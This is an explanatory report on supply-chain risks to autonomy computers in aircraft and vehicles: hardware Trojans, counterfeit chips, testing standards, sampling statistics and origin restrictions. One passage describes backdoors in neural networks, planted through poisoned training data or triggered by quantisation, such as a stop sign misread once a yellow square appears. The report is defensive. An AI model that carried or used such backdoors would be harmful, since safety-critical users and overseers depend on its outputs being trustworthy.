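# Securing the hardware and software supply chain of safety-critical autonomous vehicles and aircraft

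## How an autonomy computer is made, and what can go wrong on the way

Aircraft, drones, cars and robots that steer themselves carry an autonomy computer, which runs navigation, perception and control. No single company makes the whole computer. The vehicle maker buys most of it from a supplier, which buys chips and boards from other suppliers. Those suppliers in turn license designs and download software from other companies, and hire outside factories. The industry groups these companies into tiers. Tier 1 sells directly to the vehicle maker, tier 2 sells to tier 1, and so on. Supply-chain security is the effort to ensure that the vehicle maker gets the part it ordered, that nobody has altered it on the way, and that the parts keep coming.

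An autonomy computer is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers set by training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Each network estimates how far the aircraft is to the side of the centreline and at what angle its nose points away from it. A flight management system combines the three pairs of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. The study classes both loss of the steering data and undetected errors in the data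 as catastrophic, so it assumes design assurance level A, the strictest grade in civil aviation.

A camera can also guide the approach. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers a version in which software computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. This version is limited to clear daylight, one marked runway and an unobstructed view. The FAA and the Swiss company Daedalean have flight-tested similar neural-network guidance, according to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*. *LARD 2.0* (2026) concludes that landing by vision alone is technically feasible, though most of the work relies on private data or a single simulator. Automatic landing in general is already sold commercially, and Garmin's Autoland has passed 2,500 installations, as Comoglio reports in *Garmin Autoland Reaches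 2,500 Aircraft Across 15 Models* (2026).

### From specification to finished chip

Suppose an avionics company is building a camera-guided landing computer. It starts with a specification that states how many images the computer must process per second, at what temperatures and on how much power, and what should happen when a camera fails. The people who write it can do damage mostly by leaving out requirements. If they don't require the computer to reject unsigned updates, nobody will test whether it does.

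Next the company picks its chips. Neural networks run best on an ML processor, a chip or part of a chip built to run machine-learning models quickly, such as a graphics processor (GPU). The company could commission an ASIC, a chip designed for one application, whose logic the factory fixes permanently. It could use an FPGA, whose logic the customer configures after manufacture by loading a file, so anyone who can replace the file can replace the circuit. Most likely it buys a system on a chip (SoC), which combines general processors, an ML processor, memory controllers and other functions on one chip. That SoC is usually a commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) part, which the chip maker sells to many customers and whose design the avionics company didn't control. Condra, Horan and colleagues (2017) called such parts "an inescapable necessity" in *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Airborne Electronic Hardware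 Issues and Emerging Solutions*, a joint effort of aerospace companies and the FAA. They noted that the makers of these parts almost always have other markets in mind. Even the Pentagon has little influence over chip makers, since it bought less than one percent of the world's ASICs, according to the Defense Science Board (2017), a committee that advises it.

The SoC's designers license some of the chip's parts as ready-made blocks, called IP cores, for jobs such as accessing memory or reading a camera. Condra and colleagues mention one web marketplace that handled 12,000 of them from 400 vendors. A block's author could leave a flaw in it or hide extra logic there, and the licensee would build that into its own chip. Engineers describe the rest of the logic in a specialised programming language. Design software turns the description into logic gates and then into a layout, the geometric pattern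 of transistors and wires. An insider with access to the files, or someone who had corrupted the design software, could change the logic at any of these stages.

Such a change creates a hardware Trojan, hidden circuitry or a hidden change to existing circuitry that alters the chip's behaviour under chosen conditions. A Trojan can be small. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) describes how University of Illinois researchers showed in 2007 that adding 1,341 logic gates to a processor with about 1.8 million could give an attacker complete access to a computer.

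A mask shop then makes the masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Any alteration to a mask would appear on every chip printed from it. The foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, uses the masks to build the circuits on silicon wafers. Its staff have the whole layout, so they could edit it. They could also adjust the process so that certain transistors wear out early, or make more chips than the customer ordered without changing the design. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus described this last concern to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. In his example, a customer orders 10 million chips, and the foundry makes 11 million and secretly diverts the extra million.

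Packaging comes next, often at another company. Workers cut up the wafer and seal each chip in a case with electrical contacts, and they could swap in a different chip as they do so. A test house then checks the finished parts, and a dishonest one could sell the rejects. Testing can also miss an altered chip, because factory test equipment compares each part with a narrow list of specifications, as the National Academies explain. Extra logic that stays inactive during the test will pass. Chips also leave the factory with circuits that the maker added for its own testing and debugging and rarely documents. Condra and colleagues worried that one of these circuits might switch on by accident in flight. An attacker who knew about such a circuit could use it to gain access without adding anything to the chip.

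### From chip to aircraft

A board assembler solders the SoC to a circuit board or a smaller module, together with memory, power regulators and many cheap parts. It works from a bill of materials, the list of every component in the product. The assembler could fit a substitute, add a component that is not on the list, or leave a debugging port connected. Many things also go wrong at this stage without malice. In the 1990s, aerospace firms encountered a fault in which conductive filaments grow inside circuit boards, and they essentially eliminated it by controlling the glass fibre. According to Condra and colleagues, the problem returned when new manufacturers who had never heard of it entered the market.

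Distributors sit between all these firms and could swap or relabel anything they handle. Condra and colleagues rate the risk of receiving a fake as low when buying from the original manufacturer or its authorised distributor, and possibly very high otherwise.

The board still needs software. Firmware, the low-level code that starts and runs the hardware, comes from the chip maker, the board maker and the avionics company, any of which could alter its share. Some firmware sits in small controllers inside other chips, such as the one that manages a memory card, and buyers often don't know it exists. The usual protection is secure boot, in which each stage of start-up checks the next stage's digital signature before running it. This verifies whose key signed the code, but doesn't protect against a dishonest signer or a stolen key. The operating system controls the ML processor through drivers,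 which run above the firmware. The chip maker normally writes the drivers, so it can change how the processor behaves long after selling it. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components, so the owner can check whether a newly announced flaw affects any of them.

The neural network has its own supply chain, which Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories map in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Developers usually take images from public or commercial collections, and often start with weights that someone else has trained. Anyone who supplies the images or their labels can plant a backdoor that leaves the network working normally until a trigger appears. In one demonstration, a yellow square stuck on a stop sign made a backdoored network classify it as a speed-limit sign. Some model files can also run code when a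 developer opens them, so a downloaded network may contain ordinary malware.

A model compiler then translates the trained network into instructions for the particular ML processor. Developers usually shrink the network at the same time, for instance by rounding 32-bit numbers to 8 bits. Smith and Ingram point to research in which that rounding triggers the malicious behaviour, so a developer who tested only the full-precision network would not see it.

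At the vehicle factory, technicians install the computer, load the software and calibrate the cameras. They could load the wrong version of the software, or one that has been tampered with. Legitimate changes can also cause problems. Paul and colleagues list a recalibrated sensor or a replaced processor among the things that can make the images differ from those the network was trained on. In their design, an input filter then rejects the images, and the network produces no output.

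An autonomy computer stays in service for decades, during which repair shops replace its boards and reload its firmware. Chip makers publish lists of newly found defects for years after a part enters production. They also change designs, materials and factories for parts that the avionics company has already approved. An industry standard requires them to announce major changes, but its detailed definition of "major" is only a suggestion. The standard may also not be applied to chips inside a ready-made assembly. Condra and colleagues warn that if a memory card maker has not required its chip suppliers to follow the standard, a major change to the card's flash chip may go unnoticed until the chip fails in a test or in flight.

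An operator who skips a software update keeps a known flaw, but installing the update means trusting whoever controls the update channel. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), by the US congressional auditor GAO, names unpatched commercial software as a weakness in avionics. A fuller list that the trade outlet MeriTalk took from the report also includes malicious software uploads.

### Counterfeits, tampering and lost supply

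This supply chain can produce three kinds of failure. They differ in the motives of the people involved and in what they threaten, which can be safety, security or availability. Safety means avoiding harm to people, security means resisting deliberate interference, and availability means that a part or function is there when someone needs it.

A counterfeit part is one sold as something it is not, such as a used chip sold as new. The seller intends to deceive buyers for money, but typically neither knows which vehicle the chip will end up in nor wants it to crash. The main danger is to safety, since the part may work on the bench but fail under heat or vibration. The Defense Science Board also raised a security concern, arguing that if counterfeits can get into the military supply chain, altered parts could get in by the same route.

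Tampering is a deliberate, unauthorised change to hardware, firmware, software or a model, before or after delivery. The attacker intends an effect, though it may be spying or disabling the vehicle rather than a crash. Tampering is a security failure first, and becomes a safety failure once the effect reaches the controls. The Defense Science Board breaks an attack into four steps: learn about the target and its suppliers, build the malicious part, get it into the supply chain, and trigger it. An attack can happen at any time in production, delivery or maintenance. It is also expensive and risky, and an attacker who finds an existing flaw in a genuine part doesn't need to insert a malicious one. The board adds that the result can be hard to tell from an ordinary electrical or mechanical failure, which makes cases difficult to count.

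Loss of supply means that the part stops arriving. Often nobody intends any harm, as when a chip maker drops an old product or a factory floods. The National Academies cite malware that disrupted assembly lines at the chip maker TSMC and delayed SoC production, which they attribute only to poor security practice. A government can also cut supply on purpose by banning exports. The immediate effect is lower availability, because a vehicle without spares mostly stays out of service. Safety can suffer too, because buyers who can't get a part from the authorised source turn to brokers, where counterfeits are found.

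Real cases don't always fit into one category. The chip maker FTDI once released a driver update through Windows that disabled computers containing counterfeit copies of its chips. The harm came from the genuine manufacturer, and it fell on customers who may well have known nothing about the counterfeits or the update.

Some engineers prefer to assume that a bad part will get through, and make the vehicle cyber-resilient, meaning that it keeps doing its essential job, or recovers, during an attack. For example, a malicious update might make the landing computer place the aircraft thirty metres too far left. In a resilient design, a separate monitor on a different chip compares that position with satellite navigation, detects the disagreement, disconnects the camera guidance and has the autopilot climb away for another approach. Condra and colleagues call this a safety net, and proposed it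 for chips too complex to test fully, more to handle malfunctions than attacks. Having three cameras and three networks is not enough by itself. If all three networks run on the same type of processor, one hidden defect could disable these supposedly independent channels at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Why ML processors are harder to assure than older avionics chips

Hardware assurance is evidence-based confidence that a chip does only what it should, despite adversaries and known flaws. Aviation developed its assurance methods on small chips that changed slowly, and it adopts new kinds of chips cautiously. In 2024, the FAA approved the first cockpit display with every core of a multi-core processor switched on (ASDNews, *Collins Aerospace Receives First-Ever FAA Approval to Increase Cockpit Processing Power*, 2024), nearly two decades after desktop computers began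 using such processors. Moving to an ML processor is a much bigger step than moving to a multi-core one.

Tampering is hard to find partly because chips have so many transistors. The National Academies considered inspectors unlikely to find a handful of rogue transistors in a component with as many as a billion, even if a full inspection were possible. Large ML processors now have tens of billions. Integration also makes chips harder to inspect. When the memory controller was a separate chip, an engineer could probe the wires between it and the processor, but in an SoC those wires are inside the package.

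Chip makers treat their designs as trade secrets, which limits what a buyer may see. Condra and colleagues thought this was more a business problem than a technical one, because a supplier could document every feature, but few of its customers would want that and competitors might. However, Intel offers avionics companies a package of evidence about some of its processors, which Aubrey, Davenport and Fogli describe in *Using Intel Airworthiness Evidence Package (Intel AEP) to Meet COTS Objectives* (2022). Regulators have also filled in some of the gaps that Condra and colleagues complained of. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* now gives guidance on custom chips, licensed design blocks, off-the-shelf devices and circuit boards, though it addresses design mistakes and not sabotage. Compliance looks harder for GPUs. An appendix to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), from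 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out the challenges that EASA and Daedalean found when they analysed whether GPUs could comply with the European counterpart of that guidance. The appendix was at first confidential. Ryan reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) that EASA is now moving toward specific requirements for AI in the cockpit.

A buyer who dislikes a foundry's answers can't easily switch to another. Only one or two foundries in the world can make some of the largest SoCs, Best told Semiconductor Engineering. That makes these chips hard to clone, which is a small benefit, but it also means that many vehicles depend on the honesty and continued operation of the same few foundries.

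Avionics stay in service for decades in a fixed configuration, while the products these chips are mainly made for often last less than five years. An advisory report to the FAA warned in 1996 that systems built on commercial electronics "will be in a continuous state of recertification throughout the life cycle". The Defense Science Board found that about 70 percent of the electronics in a weapons system were obsolete or out of production before the system entered service. A company that gathers evidence about one chip will probably have to gather it again for the chip's successor, or else stockpile the old one.

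A neural network's output is hard to check. With an older flight computer, an engineer can use the specification to work out which altitude it should return for a given pressure reading, but no such specification exists for a photograph of a runway. The network in Paul and colleagues' example learned from 179,327 simulated images, and its answers are normally slightly wrong. Its squared error is about four to six times higher on night images than on daytime ones. Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but almost any image exercises almost all of a neural network, so the measure is of little use here.

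Engineers can check whether the processor did the network's arithmetic correctly by running the same weights and image on another machine and comparing the results, allowing for rounding. Checking whether the estimate was right for that runway is harder because it depends on having good test images. A Trojan that activates only for one rare pattern would pass both checks unless a tester happened to try that pattern.

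### Four views and three disputes

People who want to control these risks disagree about where to start. Some would restrict where parts come from by excluding suppliers from countries they distrust. Others would verify every part, whoever supplied it. A third group would hold every supplier to a set of security practices through flow-down, in which each customer passes the requirement to its own suppliers by contract. A fourth expects a bad part to get in eventually and would design the vehicle to survive it. A vehicle maker can do some of each, but money and engineers are limited, and the right priorities depend on three disputed questions: how often anyone tampers with parts on purpose, whether anyone would find the change, and what a vehicle maker loses by depending on foreign processors or by giving them up. If tampering is rare, most of the effort should go into counterfeits and spare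 parts. If it is common and inspectors can find it, verification looks like the best use of those resources. If it is common and inspectors can't find it, the case for controlling origin or designing for survival is much stronger.

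## Counterfeit parts: how they get in and how they are caught

Proponents of all four views take counterfeits seriously, because nobody disputes that they exist. A company that keeps buying electronics outside the manufacturers' own sales channels will probably receive some eventually. Counterfeiters keep their costs low, so their parts often carry signs of forgery that a laboratory can find, but only if it examines one of those parts.

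### What counterfeiters sell

Most counterfeiters salvage chips from discarded computers and phones rather than manufacture them, according to Mobility Engineering's *Counterfeit Electronic Parts*. Workers take the chips off the boards with soldering irons, probably on a pavement, and wash them in a river or rainwater. Then they sort the chips and print new markings on them to order.

A chip labelled as new after this process is called a recycled part. It is genuine, but the soldering iron may have cracked its case or weakened the wires inside, and damp can start corrosion that breaks a connection months later. In an aircraft, the fault might appear only under vibration, so the computer could restart in flight but work normally on the ground. Flash memory also wears out with use, so a recycled memory chip could corrupt a neural network's weights years earlier than expected.

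Chip makers sell many designs in several grades, each tested for a specific speed and temperature range. A re-marked part carries the label of a better grade or a different chip. A commercial-grade processor with an automotive label will probably run well on a test bench, but in a car parked in the summer sun, its signals may arrive too late, causing it to compute wrong values or stop.

A cloned part is an unauthorised copy of a design. The copyist may leave out features that customers rarely notice, such as error correction or protection against overheating. The copy may also fail to work with the genuine maker's next driver, as happened with fake FTDI chips.

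When a factory makes more units than it was authorised to, the overproduced parts can show up as stock that shouldn't exist. The connector maker Omnetics learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had made, Akhoundov reports in the *2025 Annual Report* of ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad parts. Such a surplus could also consist of clones. An overproduced chip may be identical to a genuine one, or it may have skipped the final tests, in which case some units will fail early.

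Some counterfeit parts are rejects that failed the factory's tests. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) shows an X-ray of a fake amplifier that appeared to be an assembly reject. Such a part may work most of the time but fail under the conditions that the factory test covers.

A falsely documented part comes with paperwork that misstates facts such as its origin, test results or batch number. The Department of Energy's *Suspect/Counterfeit Items Reporting Data* (2025) describes how the company Aventura sold Chinese-made surveillance equipment to the US government as American-made between 2006 and 2019. False test results are a more direct danger for a vehicle maker, because an engineer may rely on a cold-weather test that nobody carried out. A false batch number can also cause a recall to miss the part.

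Counterfeits can cause physical damage. Between 2017 and 2020, the owner of M.S. Hi-Tech bribed a procurement officer at the Department of Energy in return for $969,000 in contracts. Some of the firm's transistors caught fire and did more than $1.8 million of damage to a facility, and the department later identified them as suspect counterfeits. Many electric cars use the same type of transistor, which switches large currents, to drive their motors. But this fire started in an electrical cabinet, so it isn't evidence of how often counterfeits cause accidents in vehicles.

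### Why buyers leave the authorised channel

A buyer can order parts from the original manufacturer, from a distributor that the manufacturer has authorised, or from an independent distributor, which trades in whatever stock it can find. The first two usually offer a warranty, but an independent distributor may be the only one with stock.

Counterfeit parts get in mainly because vehicles stay in service long after their chips go out of production. The B-52 bomber, for example, has an expected service life of 90 years, according to Mobility Engineering. Before a chip manufacturer ends production, it invites customers to place a last order. An avionics company must then guess how many chips it will need for decades of repairs. If it guesses too low, it can redesign the board and have it approved again, or look for old stock.

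Shortages have the same effect on parts still in production. When lead times grow, buyers under pressure from their customers look online for other sources, according to Smith's *2024 Numbers Crunch*. That pressure seems to be returning. At a June 2026 conference on counterfeits, distributors and a component maker held a panel on the return of long lead times and allocation, where manufacturers ration output among customers (University of Maryland's *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026)).

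The reported cases mostly fit this account. Akhoundov found that 60 percent of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were obsolete, but another 36 percent were still in production, so avoiding obsolete chips does not eliminate the risk. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) examined US defence reports that named a supplier and found that 88 percent of the 319 suppliers were independent distributors. This percentage doesn't measure the risk of buying from a typical independent distributor, because nobody counted the deliveries without counterfeits.

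Some online sellers supply fake parts much more often than is typical. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators set up a fictitious company and ordered military-grade parts on internet purchasing platforms. None of the 16 parts they received was legitimate. Some vendors even filled orders for part numbers that don't exist.

### How many counterfeits there are

In 2012, investigators for the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeits in the defence supply chain during 2009 and 2010. The cases involved about one million parts, according to the A-CAPP Center's *Counterfeit Parts in the U.S. Department of Defense Supply Chain*. That averages more than 500 parts per case, so the number of cases is a poor measure of the number of parts. The investigators also found that companies had apparently not told the Pentagon or the police about the vast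 majority of the cases.

The Pentagon then made reporting mandatory for its own agencies in 2013 and for many contractors in 2014. Reports go to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a shared database of faulty parts. GIDEP received 526 reports of suspect counterfeits from fiscal year 2011 to 2015, most of them in the first two years, before the new rules. Officials and contractors told GAO that attention from Congress had caused the early peak, and that buyers had since become more careful in choosing distributors.

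Given GAO's own findings, better buying is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Defence agencies had labelled 268 reports in another quality database as suspect counterfeits, but only 10 of those had clearly reached GIDEP. The Defense Logistics Agency, which provides about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, filed nine GIDEP reports in five years. It sometimes reported suspicious parts only as "nonconforming", meaning they did not meet the specification. The total also depended on a few diligent companies. Two equipment manufacturers filed 122 of the 526 reports, and three independent distributors filed another 103.

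Over the same period, ERAI received more than 4,000 reports. ERAI and agency officials attributed the difference largely to companies being able to report to ERAI anonymously. ERAI also covers commercial suppliers, and GAO did not check its data.

The newer ERAI figures look fairly flat. ERAI recorded 768 suspect or nonconforming parts in 2022, 786 in 2023 and 748 in 2025. The 2024 total, calculated from Akhoundov's percentages, was higher at about 1,055, but 248 of those parts came from a single US government batch of counterfeit fan assemblies. About 69 percent of the 2025 parts, or roughly 515, were suspect counterfeits, and the rest had only failed to meet a specification.

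Chip sales grew by about 26 percent in 2025, and reports of counterfeits had historically followed sales. Akhoundov suggests that reports did not rise because about 35 percent of the growth came from high-end AI components, which are harder to fake. This can be only part of the explanation, because sales without those components still grew by roughly 17 percent, while reports fell by 7 percent even with the fans left out.

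A change in reporting rules can hide any real trend in counterfeiting. The Department of Energy received 84 reports of suspect or counterfeit items in fiscal year 2011, 31 in 2013 and 3 in 2020. Around the time this decline began, the department stopped requiring its sites to report fakes they caught on arrival. It thinks the threat is growing exponentially and cites customs seizures as evidence, but those cover counterfeit goods of every kind, and the number of seizures peaked in 2017.

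Equipment manufacturers are best placed to see a counterfeit fail in service, but they sent ERAI less than 1 percent of its 2025 reports, while independent distributors and test laboratories sent about 80 percent. Repair shops also return many units to service after finding no fault, and Mobility Engineering raises the possibility that counterfeit parts cause some of these cases. The true number of counterfeits is therefore probably well above the reported number, but nobody has the data to say by how much, or what share of all parts is counterfeit.

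### What the standards require

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes separate standards for the different kinds of companies that handle a part. Its *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is for organisations that buy parts and build them into equipment, including repair shops. They must take precautions against counterfeits in proportion to how critical the application is, and pass the requirements on to their suppliers where applicable. The standard supplements a company's general quality system.

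Independent distributors follow SAE International's *AS6081A* (2023), which requires them to identify reliable sources, assess the risk of each part, control anything suspect and report it. The current edition no longer has its own test methods and refers to AS6171 instead, according to SourceHere's *AS6081 Fraudulent/Counterfeit Electronic Parts*. ANSI's *What Is AS6081* explains that the standard counts a part as counterfeit if somebody misrepresented it "knowingly, recklessly, or negligently", so a distributor that failed to check can't use ignorance as a defence. Authorised distributors have a shorter standard, SAE International's *AS6496A* (2024).

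AS6171 specifies how laboratories test parts. It applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that nobody can trace to the original manufacturer, or that came from a broker or independent distributor (SAE International, *Test Methods Standard*, 2018). Azarian (2022) explains in *SAE AS6171* that the buyer scores the risk by combining the chance that this supplier's part is counterfeit, the effect of the part's failure on the product and the effect of the product's failure on the world. The buyer then adjusts the score for scarcity and earlier problem reports. The adjusted score places the part in one of five tiers, from very low to critical, and higher tiers call for more thorough testing.

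The standard lists 69 defects that can indicate a counterfeit, such as traces of an old marking or a missing internal wire. Each set of tests has an average confidence of detecting the defects relevant to the kind of part being tested, and the target for the moderate tier is 65 percent. A laboratory uses this tier by default if it knows nothing about the application, so a company that needs chips for a landing computer should tell the laboratory how they will be used.

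In April 2026, Das listed the 2018 edition of AS6171 as current, with a full update in progress. By June, the University of Maryland was teaching a course on the impact of the 2026 updates. While the change is under way, it is wise for buyers to name the edition in the contract.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote its standard IEC 62668 for avionics. The first part, *Process management for avionics* (2019), last amended in September 2024, sets requirements for avoiding counterfeit, fraudulent and recycled components. It also requires companies to protect the intellectual property in their own products, and gives guidance on controlling scrap, which counterfeiters could otherwise use as raw material. The second part covers the risks of buying outside the manufacturers' franchised distributors. Other industries that need high reliability, such as car making and robotics,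 may adopt the standard but don't have to.

### From purchase to quarantine

If the company building the camera-guided landing computer needs 1,000 discontinued memory chips, it should first ask the manufacturer and its authorised distributors for leftover stock, because buying from them is the most effective protection against counterfeits. But this protection depends on honest purchasing staff, as the bribery at the Department of Energy showed.

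If only an independent distributor has the chips, the company asks for papers that trace them back to the factory. The papers should list every earlier owner, with dates and batch numbers that match the labels. But papers are easy to forge, and genuine ones can be supplied with the wrong chips. In one case from the Senate hearings, subcontractors bought transistors from a firm that was both a recycler and a distributor. The transistors had earlier been sold as electronic scrap, but they appeared to be in their original packaging.

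The laboratory also looks up the part in GIDEP or ERAI. A match is a good reason for suspicion, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the part is genuine. Akhoundov found that 81 percent of the parts reported in 2025 had never appeared in ERAI's records before.

Testing starts with the cheapest effective methods, according to the *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for people who accredit laboratories. An inspector looks over all 1,000 chips, then examines a sample under magnification for sanding marks, odd dimensions or traces of earlier solder. Solvents can reveal false labels. Acetone used to wipe many of them off, but counterfeiters have since improved their printing. Some still make obvious mistakes. Das shows a fake Motorola microcontroller that lacks the country of origin printed on the real one.

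The laboratory can also identify the metals in the contacts by shining X-rays on them and measuring the X-rays they give off. A pure tin coating on a part that the manufacturer coated with tin and lead suggests that somebody has refinished the contacts. Ordinary X-ray images show the size of the silicon chip and the wires that connect it, without opening the package. These images are most useful when compared with an image of a part known to be genuine.

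Decapsulation is a destructive test that removes a part's package, often with acid, to expose the silicon chip. The inspector can then read the maker's name and design number on the chip, which a counterfeiter can't easily change. A wrong or missing chip can be enough to show that the part is counterfeit. However, this check won't catch recycled or overproduced parts, because they contain the right chip.

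Electrical tests come at the end of the default sequence. In the moderate tier, they measure the chip with a steady current at room temperature, so they could easily miss a re-marked chip that fails only in the cold. More demanding tests run the chip through its functions at high and low temperatures. In ERAI's 2025 data, 24 percent of suspect counterfeits had passed an electrical test and 12 percent had failed one. Most of the rest had no reported electrical result. The comparison probably exaggerates how weak the test is, because ERAI classes a part that fails only electrically as nonconforming rather than counterfeit. On the other hand, Akhoundov notes that companies often leave passed tests out of their reports.

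If the laboratory finds a suspect part, it stops testing the lot and tells its customer, who can reject the lot or pay for more tests. The customer should lock the chips away rather than return them for a refund, because the seller may then offer them to somebody else. Companies under the Pentagon's reporting rule have 60 days to file a report with GIDEP. One contractor told GAO that it files as soon as it has any indication of a counterfeit. The Defense Logistics Agency wanted much stronger evidence before filing and could take far longer, and other buyers had no warning during that time.

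### What a sample can miss

Laboratories don't run every test on all 1,000 chips. If a fraction p of the lot is bad and the laboratory picks n chips at random, each pick is good with probability 1 − p. All n are good with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of catching at least one bad chip is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes that the lot is much larger than the sample and that the test detects every bad chip in the sample.

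| Share of the lot that is bad | 5 chips sampled | 50 chips sampled | 149 chips sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 39% | 78% |
| 2% | 10% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a small share p of the chips in a lot is counterfeit, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes a random sample of about 3/p chips. Halving the share of counterfeits therefore doubles the number of chips to test.

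Visual inspection mainly costs labour, but decapsulation destroys every chip sampled. The company would have to destroy 149 of its 1,000 chips for roughly 95 percent confidence of catching a 2 percent contamination. Small lots lose a larger share. In a lot of 200 with four bad chips, the company would have to destroy 105, more than half the purchase, according to an exact calculation that allows for the lot shrinking as chips are sampled. Few buyers will agree to that, since they went to an independent distributor because the chips were scarce.

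A laboratory might open five chips instead. If the whole lot is fake, the first chip will reveal it. If all five are genuine, the laboratory can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 45 percent of the chips in the lot are fake.

This is why small samples often miss the fakes in a mixed lot. A dishonest seller can add 20 fakes to 980 genuine chips, and an honest distributor can produce the same mixture by combining leftovers from several customers. A random sample of 50 will miss all the fakes a little more than a third of the time, leaving all 20 among the 950 chips that the company installs. A seller who puts genuine chips at the start of each reel is even more likely to escape detection if the laboratory samples only from there. Sorting the lot by date code and surface texture before sampling helps, because the laboratory can then open a few chips from each group.

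The AS6171 sampling plan accepts a lot only if the sample contains no suspect parts, and the formula already assumes this rule. Imperfect tests increase the number of chips that must be sampled. If a test detects a bad chip only 65 percent of the time, and its misses are random, the required sample rises from 149 chips to 229. But the misses may well not be random. A fake good enough to pass a certain test will probably pass it every time, in which case a larger sample doesn't help. In 2022, Azarian wrote that the field still needed unbiased data on how well the tests work.

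### Processor modules

Counterfeiters already sell some of the types of parts used in autonomy computers. Programmable logic chips, which include FPGAs, were the type most often reported to ERAI in 2025, at more than 15 percent of the total, and the FPGA brand Xilinx was again the most frequent target. Microprocessors and memory chips were also among the largest groups. Raspberry Pi, which makes small single-board computers, and Supermicro, which makes servers and their circuit boards, were among the brands reported for the first time. ERAI lists only the brand, so the reported items may have been complete computers or minor components.

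A modern ML processor is very hard to clone, and a fake with a simpler chip inside will fail a realistic test. The buyer can load a neural network, measure its speed and compare the outputs with those of a known good unit. This doesn't damage the module, so the buyer can test every one. Some processors also contain a secret key from the factory. The buyer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the maker's records confirm which chip it is, even if the label is false. If the processor has no such key, the buyer can't rely on the model name that the module reports, because a counterfeiter could have altered the firmware.

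These checks work poorly against recycled parts. A processor from a scrapped server is genuine, so it passes them, even though years of heat may have used up much of its life. The maker could help by recording which serial numbers it has sold and activated, and some memory devices record their own wear.

Checking the processor also misses the smaller parts around it. The module's assembler may have bought any of these from an independent distributor, and the avionics company receives them already soldered down, often under a heat spreader. It can X-ray the module, but the parts overlap in the image, and opening even one memory chip may ruin a module that costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. A company that buys 40 modules can't destroy enough of them to learn much.

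Whole boards can be fake too. Das shows pictures of a genuine network card next to a suspect one, front and back. The 2018 edition of AS6171 covers individual parts. As of April 2026, a method for complete assemblies was still awaiting release with the rest of the update. A module buyer therefore depends heavily on the assembler's purchasing records and should ask for them before ordering.

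## The case for restricting where parts come from

Tests for counterfeits detect signs of forgery, but a government that wanted to alter a chip could work through the genuine manufacturer. The altered chip would leave the right factory with the right markings and valid papers, so it would pass those tests. People who want to restrict where parts come from have this case in mind, and they argue that buyers who can't tell a good chip from an altered one should at least choose who makes their chips.

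Their argument starts with how hard it is to find a few altered transistors in a large ML processor. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the US, used similar reasoning to justify new rules on chips. According to its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), antivirus software and firewalls generally can't detect malicious logic in the silicon, and such logic may stay there for the life of the device.

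Suppose p is the probability that somebody has altered a delivered chip, and d is the probability that inspection would find the change. The buyer then installs an altered chip with probability p(1 − d). If d is 5 percent, inspecting every chip lowers the risk by 5 percent, while switching to a supplier half as likely to deliver an altered chip lowers it by 50 percent. If d were 95 percent, inspection would be a much better choice. The case for controlling origin therefore depends heavily on d being low.

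The case also depends on p differing between countries. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require manufacturers to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. A Chinese chip maker ordered to alter a part would have little chance of resisting in court. Its good record is only weak reassurance, because it shows how the company behaved before it received such an order. These laws let officials demand help, but they are not evidence that anyone has used this power to tamper with a vehicle's chips.

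Updates prolong the problem, because a buyer that inspects an autonomy computer on delivery has checked only the version installed that day. The FCC pointed out that chips able to run instructions can later accept new firmware, respond to remote signals or activate dormant code. An airline therefore has to trust whoever signs the landing computer's updates for as long as the aircraft flies, and a change of government or owner could make that trust misplaced ten years after the purchase.

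### The Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon has bought some of its chips on this principle for more than twenty years. In 2004 it and the National Security Agency signed a contract with IBM for guaranteed access to its American chip factories, where staff with security clearances handled military designs. This Trusted Foundry programme later grew into a network of accredited suppliers that also make masks and design, package and test chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits these companies after examining who owns them, who can access the designs and how they track the chips. The Pentagon therefore trusts the chips mostly because it has vetted the people and facilities that produce them.

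The programme mainly covered ASICs designed for military use, so it does little for an avionics company that buys a COTS SoC. It also relied heavily on one supplier. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi government fund, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes. The trusted factories could still make many older chips, but not the leading ML processors. Partly for that reason, the Pentagon has since moved towards verifying chips from other factories.

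### What the Covered List blocks

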